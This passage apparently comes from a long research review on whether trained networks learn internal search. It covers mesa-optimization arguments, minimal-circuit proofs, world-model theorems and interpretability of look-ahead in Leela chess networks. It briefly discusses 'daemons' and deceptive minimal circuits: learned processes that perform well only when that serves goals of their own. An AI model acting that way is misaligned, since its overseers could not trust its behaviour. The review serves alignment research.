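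Vendrov limits his conclusion to comparing candidates and excludes control, so a network could still represent a goal and steer towards it. He also allows an exception for randomized mazes, where search may need few or no extra resources, and a preference for simplicity could then determine whether training produces it. He also says that evolution is a poor guide to training because of the "genomic bottleneck". The genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, so evolution is under pressure to find short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point, and add that developers would introduce a similar bottleneck if they trained one system to design networks for many tasks.

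Wentworth answers the objection about computation by arguing that a general search need not require much of it. The search can generate its own heuristics, for instance by ignoring some of a problem's constraints, and it can call itself on subproblems. Both abilities give more reason to have one general component, and generating heuristics also reduces the number of candidates the network must examine.

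Vendrov said the post had substantially raised his expectation of finding something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation. He called the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument for it. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and so not for the transformers in common use. He still rejected the compression argument, at least for the training methods of the time, because he thought training selects for small weights, not short programs.

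### Small weights, short programs and small circuits

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals passing between its units. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. Training therefore favours networks with a low weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. Replying to Vendrov under Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq said he had some mathematics hinting that a low norm and a short description might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov answered that if the two exerted roughly the same pressure, this would be a crux for him.

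Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight with a fixed precision. Musat proved that the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function grows in step with K/log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as K grows. For a shortest program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000, which is the number of nonzero weights if each has the smallest permitted size.

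The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can reproduce a network from a list of its nonzero weights and their positions. Each position takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the list's length, so a network with few nonzero weights gives a short program. Conversely, the pattern of which weights are zero can encode any program, and the network can then run it by looping.

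This supports much of Bushnaq's view, but not the whole compression argument. The equivalence holds only for the best possible solution, which training may never reach. Musat also reports preliminary work on how likely different functions are when the weights follow common random distributions. Those distributions seem unlikely to favour short programs in the same way, which counts somewhat against Wentworth's argument that compact policies correspond to more networks. The proof also puts no limit on how long a looped network can run, so a function whose shortest program is a huge brute-force search would have a low norm even though no real network could finish computing it. The proof therefore doesn't answer Vendrov's objection about the fixed budget.

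There is a different result for networks that don't loop. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) considered ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. He argued that minimizing a weighted sum of the absolute sizes of their parameters amounts to finding a circuit that fits the data with an almost minimal number of nodes. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, each of which happens once. A program can repeat a single written step a thousand times, but a circuit needs a thousand copies of it. Circuit size is therefore closer to a measure of computation than of program length.

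The two results suggest that the effect of favouring small weights depends on whether the network has loops. It favours short programs, which are often searches, in networks with loops, but small circuits in networks without them. Favouring small circuits works against searches that evaluate many candidates, because they need large circuits.

Whether the smallest circuit for a problem can contain a search is disputed. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an older name for a learned process with goals of its own. He suspected not, because a daemon would have to reason about whether performing well served its goals, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and assume the answer was yes. But he saw no efficient way to prove this by turning a given daemon into a smaller circuit, because the daemon's parts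 might be hopelessly tangled. He also thought the question mattered little in practice, since almost all realistic training is strongly biased toward simplicity.

Hubinger and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 from daemons to optimizers in general. They conjectured that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the shortest chain of steps can be a mesa-optimizer. They reasoned that a penalty on computing time pushes training to work out heuristics in advance instead of leaving the optimization to the network. They called the conjecture speculative, and a few months later Hubinger argued against it in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considered tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". The fastest way to handle every task of that form may be to train a small model on the examples, which is a search over models. If training combines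 many such tasks into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task has to run such a search too.

A reader objected that the smallest circuit would contain the results of the search, not the search itself. The reader argued that people train models to recognize images only because nobody can write the direct program, which would be faster. With several tasks, the circuit could work out which task it faced and apply the right ready-made policy. Hubinger replied that this seems hard for some families of problems, such as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. If there are enough such functions, looking up the answer would take a larger circuit than following the slope downhill. The reader did not expect a lookup table to beat general learning there, but still expected very good heuristics to do so.

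This disagreement resembles the one about N. The smallest circuit stores ready-made policies when there are few of them or they share parts, and it searches when there are many problems and each has its own answer. Hubinger's formal proof doesn't show which case applies to realistic tasks, because it assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches for a policy and then runs it.

Experiments on trained networks so far fit both pictures. Studies that Musat cites found that networks that have memorized all their training data sometimes start to generalize later, under weight decay alone. They also found that weight decay produces simple and powerful internal representations on small tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Vendrov accepted an example of this kind as showing that weight decay can slowly replace memorization with an algorithm that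 generalizes. But a good method for modular addition isn't a search, so this is evidence that training compresses, but not that compression leads to search. The language models that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined had learned many overlapping rules for arithmetic, although the ordinary method of addition is very short. Training didn't find that short method, possibly because it needs a chain of steps that a model has no room for in one pass.

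### Depth and shared weights

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. This also rules out some kinds of search, such as the maze program that marks cells outward from the start, one cell farther each round. If each round takes one step, a network limited to 50 steps can't reach an exit 200 cells away.

The network could instead find all pairs of cells one step apart, then combine these to find the pairs within two steps, then four, and so on. Eight rounds cover distances up to 256. A maze of 400 cells has 160,000 ordered pairs, so a round that tries every cell as the midpoint for every pair makes 64 million checks. That is within Vendrov's figure of 100 million operations per step, and each round might take two or three steps. The limit on depth therefore doesn't necessarily rule out path-finding, but it favours methods that do many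 operations at once. A researcher who expected a list of routes or a spreading frontier inside such a network might not recognize what it was doing.

Each of the eight rounds performs the same operation, which a recurrent network could learn once and reuse. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, so the network would have to learn the operation separately in each layer that uses it. Kees and colleagues conclude that this makes any algorithm that reuses a subroutine, such as a function that evaluates positions, much longer to describe than it looks. If the subroutine takes a million parameters and the search needs it six times in succession, a transformer uses six million. Vendrov accepted Wentworth's argument from recursion only for recurrent networks because the saving comes from reusing one component.

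The obstacle is smaller when a network can evaluate candidates in parallel. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it can use one learned evaluator on several candidates at different positions. It needs separate copies of the evaluator only for evaluations that depend on earlier ones. That would make a wide, shallow comparison easier to learn than a deep tree search.

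Transformers seem to settle on candidate answers in their early layers and refine them in later ones. Kees and colleagues also suggest that a search inside a transformer might alternate between using a tentative answer to find the constraints it breaks and using the constraints to improve the answer. But they add that transformers may simply use a large collection of heuristics and contain nothing anyone would call search.

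These limits apply to particular designs, and developers can change them. Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can store and recall information to be more likely to search, because memory gives them more time to compute. Looped transformers have such memory, and Musat describes them as very useful in practice. A language model that writes intermediate text before it answers also gains extra computation steps. Developers can also attach a hand-written tree search to a network, in which case Hubinger and colleagues expect the network to gain less from developing its own search.

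### Learned answers and computed answers

The question is whether a network trained to recall solutions will end up computing them. In the terms of Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the tuning in the toy model is amortized optimization and the network's own x bits are direct optimization. Nearly all current machine learning is amortized, including the training of language models to predict text.

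Millidge gives another practical reason for this, besides how little computation each answer takes. Computing a solution from scratch is often very hard, while researchers know how to train models well on solved examples. Direct optimization has done best in board games and other small, well-defined domains. It has more trouble when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part or when the planner can't see the whole situation, and most practical problems have at least one of these features.

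Direct optimization has an advantage on problems unlike anything in the training data. An amortized optimizer is limited by its examples, which Millidge illustrates with the suggestion of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data contain only people's speculation about what such a book might say, so a better model would imitate that speculation better. The model could produce the real solution only through a lucky mistake in how it generalizes. A direct optimizer doesn't have this limit, because it evaluates solutions by whether they work.

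This is the best reason to think that some new problems need direct optimization, but it depends on what the network has learned from its data. The network may have learned rules that cover new cases, as language models have for arithmetic, but nobody knows how far such rules extend towards problems that no person has solved. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far from their training data, and suspects the same is true of any method that learns a function from examples.

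Training can also combine the two kinds of optimization without anyone planning it. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, so training an amortized optimizer could produce a direct one inside it. Millidge's example is linear regression. Language models can learn to fit a line to example points in their input, possibly by running several steps of something like gradient descent within their layers. He is unsure how far this goes. In 2022 he thought that powerful direct optimizers were quite hard to implement inside a network because it had a fixed number of layers, no recurrence, and no support for the branching of a tree search, but that this might change as networks grew or their designs improved. He expected advanced AI to combine the two kinds but to be mostly amortized.

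### Whether training can reach it

Because training proceeds by small improvements instead of comparing all possible networks, it might never produce a network that searches, even if such a network would perform best. Hubinger and colleagues call a network reachable if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. They think reachability may be a serious obstacle for search, because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all. A component that compares plans is useless without one that proposes them, and neither helps much if the network can't predict what a plan would lead to. Heuristics don't have this problem, since each new rule can improve the score by itself.

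Jacob Cannell, commenting on Wentworth's post, thought it nearly tautological that sufficiently trained systems would contain general search, because training explores the space of all circuits, which includes search algorithms. But training won't necessarily find every algorithm in that space, whether search or the ordinary method of addition.

Training may reach search more easily by way of heuristics. A rule for judging how good the current situation is has some use in itself, for example in deciding how cautious to be. Once a network has such a rule and can roughly predict what its next action will do, comparing two possible actions is a small addition, and looking another step ahead is another. Each stage would raise the score a little. A reader of Vendrov's post similarly predicted that networks would learn many heuristics about what usually works and then a more efficient search that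 uses them. Vendrov agreed that networks might already be doing this. On this path, search would appear gradually and contribute only a few of the bits at first.

Training on human behaviour might also put search inside a network. People often plan, so a network that predicts what they do or write may have to model planning, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then reuse the same machinery for itself. One of their readers pointed out that such a network would differ from a mesa-optimizer as they originally described it. Its overall policy would decide when to use the planning machinery and for what purpose, so the network would contain an optimizer without being one, and the machinery's objective could change from one use to the next. Another reader expected an even less clear division, in which networks might become broadly capable on unfamiliar tasks without having one part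 that holds an objective and another that pursues it, much as most people have no single goal that they could name.

If search develops in one large step instead of many small ones, it might appear suddenly. Wentworth warns that a system could improve very quickly once it acquires general-purpose search, particularly if it has already learned many widely useful heuristics, because the search could use all of them at once.

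## What can be proved from broad competence

Whether training leads to search seems to depend on a network's depth, the penalty on its weights and the variety of its tasks. A theorem about competence could avoid these details by showing that every system that does well on a wide enough range of problems must contain a search, however its developers built or trained it. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind about world models, which predict the results of actions, but extending them to search is harder.

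### Behaviour and architecture

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Roughly, a system behaves like an agent if it steers the world towards some outcome in many different circumstances. It has the architecture of an agent if it contains a goal and a world model, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that was useful, kept the spirit of the question and made the answer yes.

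A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample here too. Garrabrant replied that perhaps such a table can only come about if something agent-like searches for it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, since somebody still has to pick out a good one.

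This saves the conjecture but makes it much less relevant to search inside a network. Training is a search through parameter settings, so every trained network has a search in its causal history, whether or not it searches internally. Garrabrant wanted to count evolution as agent-like, which would cover the Sphex wasp, an insect that repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. But he suspected that evolution alone might not produce much more than wasp-like behaviour unless the animal itself contains an optimizer. That suspicion is close to the claim about internal search, and it still needs a proof.

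Wentworth asks for the stronger conclusion in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He wants to prove that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process. He uses "search" in his broad sense, meaning anything that takes in a problem and returns a plan. But he also requires the search process to be a separate part that exchanges only problems and plans with the rest of the system, apart from random noise. He does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. He also rejects any theorem that assumes a world without hidden states, because it would not apply to everyday life. Another forum member, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof.

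The word "robustly" matters, as an example from a reader, Alex Flint, shows. He imagined a program that waits 24 hours and then takes over many computers through an unknown security flaw. The computer running it appears to steer a large part of the internet, but it has no world model and does no planning. Adam Jermyn replied that the program works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. Ruthenis suggested imagining a thermostat that could keep a room warm even while a hostile civilization tried to cool it. Wentworth said he had always meant robustness to be part of the premise.

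Flint also questioned whether modelling and planning have to be separate parts. He described an agent that starts with some plan and draws several possible models of the world. It scores each model against the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models with better scores. After many repetitions, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first modelled the world and then planned. But it never stores an overall picture of the world, and someone reading its code might struggle to separate the modelling from the planning. Flint's agent generally needs more computation, and he thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep the two apart. His agent is a counterexample to Wentworth's idea of separate parts, but hardly to the need for search, since it still improves a plan step by step.

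In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair describes a 2024 project to state the question mathematically. The plan is to score every policy's performance across a varied class of environments, then discard policies that score too low or have descriptions that are too long. The length limit removes lookup tables, but it can't be too strict, because even a real agent might not fit in a ten-line program. Altair hoped for a formula that would take a network's size, running time and performance and return the least "agent structure" it could have. A lookup table would have roughly none.

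Nobody has yet defined the amount of agent structure or several other quantities in the formula. Altair therefore says there is no theorem or even a conjecture, because a conjecture must be a mathematical statement that is either true or false. He expects some version of the idea to be true, but would find it equally exciting if a policy with no agent structure performed robustly well. One of the weaker results he suggests is that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. A group at Google DeepMind proved something close to this in 2025.

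### New goals in a fixed world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Each action takes the agent from its current state to another with some fixed probability, called the transition probability. For example, pushing a stiff door might get a robot from outside a room to inside with probability 0.3. The agent always knows which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

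A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has depth 3 and two acceptable sequences.

The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n. They make no assumption about its training or internal design, except that it never chooses at random. They prove that its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

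√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time, P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

At depth 11, an observer could mistake a probability of 0.5 for anything between 0.26 and 0.74, but at depth 101 the estimate is fairly good. Greater depth can also make up for frequent failure. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one reveals about as much at depth 1,001 as a much better agent does at depth 101. The estimate can still be poor for rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 101 can be 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

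The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the robot can succeed in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. It must choose an arm before the first push. Since P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so when k is 2 the best agent raises its right arm. The chance of at most three openings is 0.65, so when k is 3 the best agent raises its left arm. An observer who doesn't know P can try each value of k, see the robot switch arms at 3, and estimate P as 3/10.

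An agent with δ = 0.5 only has to choose an option at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Each push counts as two subgoals, reaching the door to push it and then getting the required result, and raising an arm adds one more. So ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and the depths of 11 and 101 in the table correspond to five and fifty pushes.

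Real agents rarely meet such a strict standard. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All of them failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. But the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth at which the agent did well on average.

A second theorem shows that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons to light a lamp. The first button is the better choice whether the probabilities of success are 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't infer useful limits on any transition probability from even a perfect agent of this kind.

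### Hidden states and changed worlds

The first theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that acts at random can hide some of what it has learned. If its failure rate may be as high as one half, it can choose between the two arms by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half, and the guarantee is weaker than the first theorem's. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest error with 50 attempts is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

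Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent chooses without randomness. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P is 0.2, one success is slightly less likely than seven failures in a row (0.21) but more likely than eight (0.17). If a perfect agent prefers seven failures to one success, but one success to eight failures, an observer can conclude that P lies between 0.188 and 0.204.

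The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to reason about which arm to raise. The goals also refer to the real states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the transition probabilities. Adding a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

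Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to describing an agent's internal workings. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions, and Nayebi measures how far its success rate falls below the best possible bettor's, averaged over many bets. Suppose two mornings look the same, but the barometer fell the day before one of them and rose the day before the other. The chance of rain is 80 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second. An agent that remembers nothing about the day before has to bet the same way both times, so it wins half its bets on average. The best bettor wins 80 per cent, so the agent's success rate is 37.5 per cent lower. If such cases are common in the test, an agent can't have a small average shortfall unless its memory distinguishes them.

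This conclusion is about what the agent must store, so it is stronger than the claim that an observer could infer a model from the agent's choices. It applies only to distinctions that the bets reward, and it doesn't show how the agent uses its memory. Nayebi also proves that single bets at even odds can't reveal an agent's full predictions, because a perfect bettor backs an outcome with a 60 per cent chance just as it backs one with a 90 per cent chance. To recover the probabilities, an observer has to offer the agent choices between betting on the same event and entering lotteries with different odds.

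All these theorems assume that the world stays the same. They do allow new goals, where search seemed to have the clearest advantage over stored responses, but people also cope when the world itself changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose performance stays close to the best possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of which things influence which. If its performance is the best possible under those changes, the model is exact.

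Adapting to changes in how the world works takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed world, as Richens and colleagues point out. For example, as long as a boiler and its pressure gauge keep working the same way, an agent can plan for any goal if it knows how each of its actions affects the pressure and the reading together. It doesn't need to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round. If someone jams the gauge, an agent that does know this can tell that the reading no longer shows the pressure.

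### From a world model to search

A search needs predictions of what each option would lead to, so these theorems establish one of its ingredients. But a policy can contain a model without using it to choose actions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. Similarly, an observer can work out how fast a bus travels from its timetable and a map, but passengers can use the timetable without thinking about speed.

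An agent could have a recoverable world model without doing any search, because it could look up its choices in a stored table. The world with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Testing each one with 50 attempts takes 51 bets, one for each value of k from 0 to 50, or 102,000 bets in all. The table would store the right first choice for each bet, plus 380 entries (20 × 19) for the action that leads from each state towards each other state. It would then act perfectly on every goal of this kind, and an observer could recover the whole world model from its choices to within about 0.07, although the table would never compare two plans or compute a prediction.

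Someone could shrink the table by storing, for each transition, only the value of k at which the choice switches. Dividing that value by 50 gives roughly the transition probability, so the shorter table is nearly the world model itself. A program using it would consult its model on every bet, but only to check whether k is below the stored value. This is a heuristic, like carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half.

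A library of heuristics that met the theorem's standard would also have to contain a world model, so finding a world model in a network isn't evidence that the network uses search rather than such a library. Recovering the model also requires the agent's answers to many separate goals, so the theorem doesn't show that the network represents the whole model while it works on any one goal. Richens and colleagues note that people also generalize to new tasks through quick heuristics and similarity to past cases, and that not every situation needs slow deliberation.

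The table covers only the goals that the proof uses, but the theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n. Even in this tiny world, a subgoal can be defined by any set of the 100 state-action pairs, which gives about 10^30 possible subgoals. No system could store an answer for each, so an agent that met the full standard would have to work out many of its answers at run time. This supports Premise 3. As before, though, the size argument rules out a pure table but doesn't show what the agent would use instead.

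A proof of search would probably have to start from harder goals. For example, the robot might have to be in one of a given set of states after its first step, in one of another set after its second, and so on for ten steps. The best first action may depend on all ten sets. One efficient method works backwards from the last step, scoring each action in each state and keeping the best. It scores 1,000 actions (10 steps × 20 states × 5 actions), compared with nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions. This method compares options, so it is a search even on a fairly narrow definition. But an agent that is allowed to fall short of the best by some margin might manage with approximate rules, and a proof would have to rule that out. It would also have to show that the agent itself calculates this way, since two programs can give identical answers by different methods.

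None of the 2026 results by Cifuentes, Nayebi or Khetarpal and colleagues shows that a capable agent plans or searches. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) come closest to the subject in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents which can carry out a wide range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which make good predictions only for the states and actions that matter to those intentions. In tabletop robotics tasks, a search using such models had fewer options to consider at each step and earned higher rewards than one using full models, but the researchers supplied the search procedure themselves.

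The theorems may still make it more plausible that training produces search. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might never reach a search procedure, because its parts are of little use separately. If broad competence already requires a network to learn how its world works, then much of the difficult learning happens whether or not the network searches. Adding search might then be a small step, if the network stores its knowledge in a form that a planning component can query. A world model spread across thousands of separate responses, like the one in the table of bets, would not help such a component much.

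## Search found inside chess, Sokoban and maze-solving networks

The theorems about competent agents do not settle whether a network uses its knowledge of the world to plan. To find out, researchers have trained networks on games and puzzles and looked inside them, with two predictions to test. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a plain network that played chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov expected training to produce search mainly where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes. Chess is full of regularities, so the two predictions differ for chess.

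How much a finding of search in a network shows depends on three things. The search has to affect the network's output, since researchers can sometimes decode future moves from a network that doesn't use them. To count as general, it should still work when the goal changes. And if new problems require search, networks that have it should do better on unfamiliar problems than networks that don't.

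### Strong chess without tree search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a transformer could play chess without a tree search. The team, at Google DeepMind, took every position from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The team then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, a short program has the network score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

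In fast games against people on Lichess, this system reached a rating of 2895, within the grandmaster range. Against other programs its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People resign lost games, while programs play on. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish the network's occasional blunders more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, add that online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and that nobody has tested such networks in games with long thinking times.

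The network can't have memorized its answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4 per cent of the test puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training had distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's calculation into the network. They did not look inside it, so it could have learned to search or learned a very good collection of heuristics. They also compared smaller networks that had different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of the puzzles. If each layer carried a search one step further, we might expect the deepest network to do best, but its layers also had to be thinner, which may have offset the benefit of depth.

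This is a weaker test of the 2019 prediction than it seems, because Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a network that learned chess from rewards. Here, training compressed answers that a search program had already worked out.

The comparisons with other programs are more informative about what search adds. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on it, each combine a policy network, which suggests moves, with a value network, which judges positions. A program can use the policy network alone by playing its top suggestion, but to use the value network alone it must try each legal move and score the resulting position. The full programs use both networks in a tree search, limited in these comparisons to 400 simulated continuations.

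| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | Top suggestion | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | Scores the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | Top suggestion | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | Scores the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
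| Leela, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's transformer | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |

Tree search raises Leela's rating by 566 points, so by the Elo formula the full program should score about 96 per cent of the points against its own policy network. Using the value network to evaluate positions just one move ahead cuts Leela's puzzle failures from 11.4 to 4.1 per cent. This isn't a clean comparison with the policy network, because the value network makes a different kind of prediction and has to run about 30 times per move. But the result suggests that these policy networks had not learned to do internally everything a small external search would do.

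The transformer's lack of a plan also showed in won positions. Its training labels scored every forced win at 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning lines without finishing one. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent.

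Recognition does very well in other positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, shows a network finding the only drawing move in a "fortress", a position where the side with fewer pieces can't win but can keep its opponent out indefinitely. Looking a few moves ahead helps little there, because the situation stays the same however long play continues.

### Looking for future moves inside Leela

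In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves inside a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates these lists, and components called attention heads copy information between squares.

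In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that move while it is still choosing the knight move, and h4 is an obvious place to look for it.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which works as follows:

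1. Run the network on the real position and record the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Change one small detail of the board, such as what stands on h6, so that the right move is no longer best.
3. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
4. Run it on the real position again, but at one layer replace the activations for a single square with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

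They chose alterations that greatly changed this network's output but barely changed the output of a smaller, weaker Leela network, because any behavior the two networks share probably comes from shallow heuristics.

Replacing the activations at layer 10 for the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The log odds are the logarithm of the chance that the network plays the move divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a fall of 1.88 would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. The altered square and the square of the first move were bound to matter. Among the other squares, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average fall of 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37.

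The network also has to carry what it computes about the third move back to the first. One attention head in layer 12 often does this, using a table of 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Removing the one weight that links the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing all the other 4,095 weights at once had much less effect.

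Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Among the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from passing on information from that piece's new square, but left the move itself visible to the network. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the drop was probably not just a general result of damaging the network. The network seems to use these heads to work out what a piece will do once it has moved.

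A further test used a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, to predict the square of the third move. It was 92 per cent accurate. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't simply working out the answer for itself. A probe can show that a network holds a prediction, but an intervention is needed to show that the output depends on it. An intervention alone might not reveal what the altered activations represent. The case for look-ahead in Leela is strong because both methods point to the same squares.

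The chess study by Jenner and colleagues covers only some positions. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the full network solved and a weaker one failed, because they wanted positions where look-ahead was likely. The results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent doesn't capture on the square of the first move. The study also followed only one line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process that Jenner and colleagues say "one might call *search*".

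The network's training is a further complication, because the network learned to reproduce how often a tree search, guided by an earlier network, had visited each move. Vendrov was unsure about AlphaZero's policy network for this reason. He had expected heuristics in domains with many regularities. Look-ahead did develop in such a domain, but in a network trained to copy the results of a search.

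### Several lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela compares candidate moves. It used 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of roughly one half. Altering the activations for the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. So Leela represents continuations of both lines in a single pass, and each continuation supports its own first move. The test doesn't show that a separate step weighs the lines against each other, because the probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one line makes the other more likely even without such a step.

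Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced the layers of a newer Leela network with close approximations made of many simpler units. Most of these units respond to something a chess player could name, such as a square that a bishop can reach. The researchers traced the calculation behind each candidate move by suppressing units and measuring how the probability of each move changed. The calculations for different moves ran largely in parallel.

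If the network works out some consequences of several moves and then favours the best, it is doing a small search even in the narrow sense. But comparing the moves may not contribute much, because choosing among three moves narrows the options by less than two bits. A position typically has about 30 legal moves, so heuristics probably discard most of them. The calculations Lin and colleagues describe also end in a score for each move, as the arithmetic heuristics in language models do for each possible answer, but in chess the score depends partly on what would happen later.

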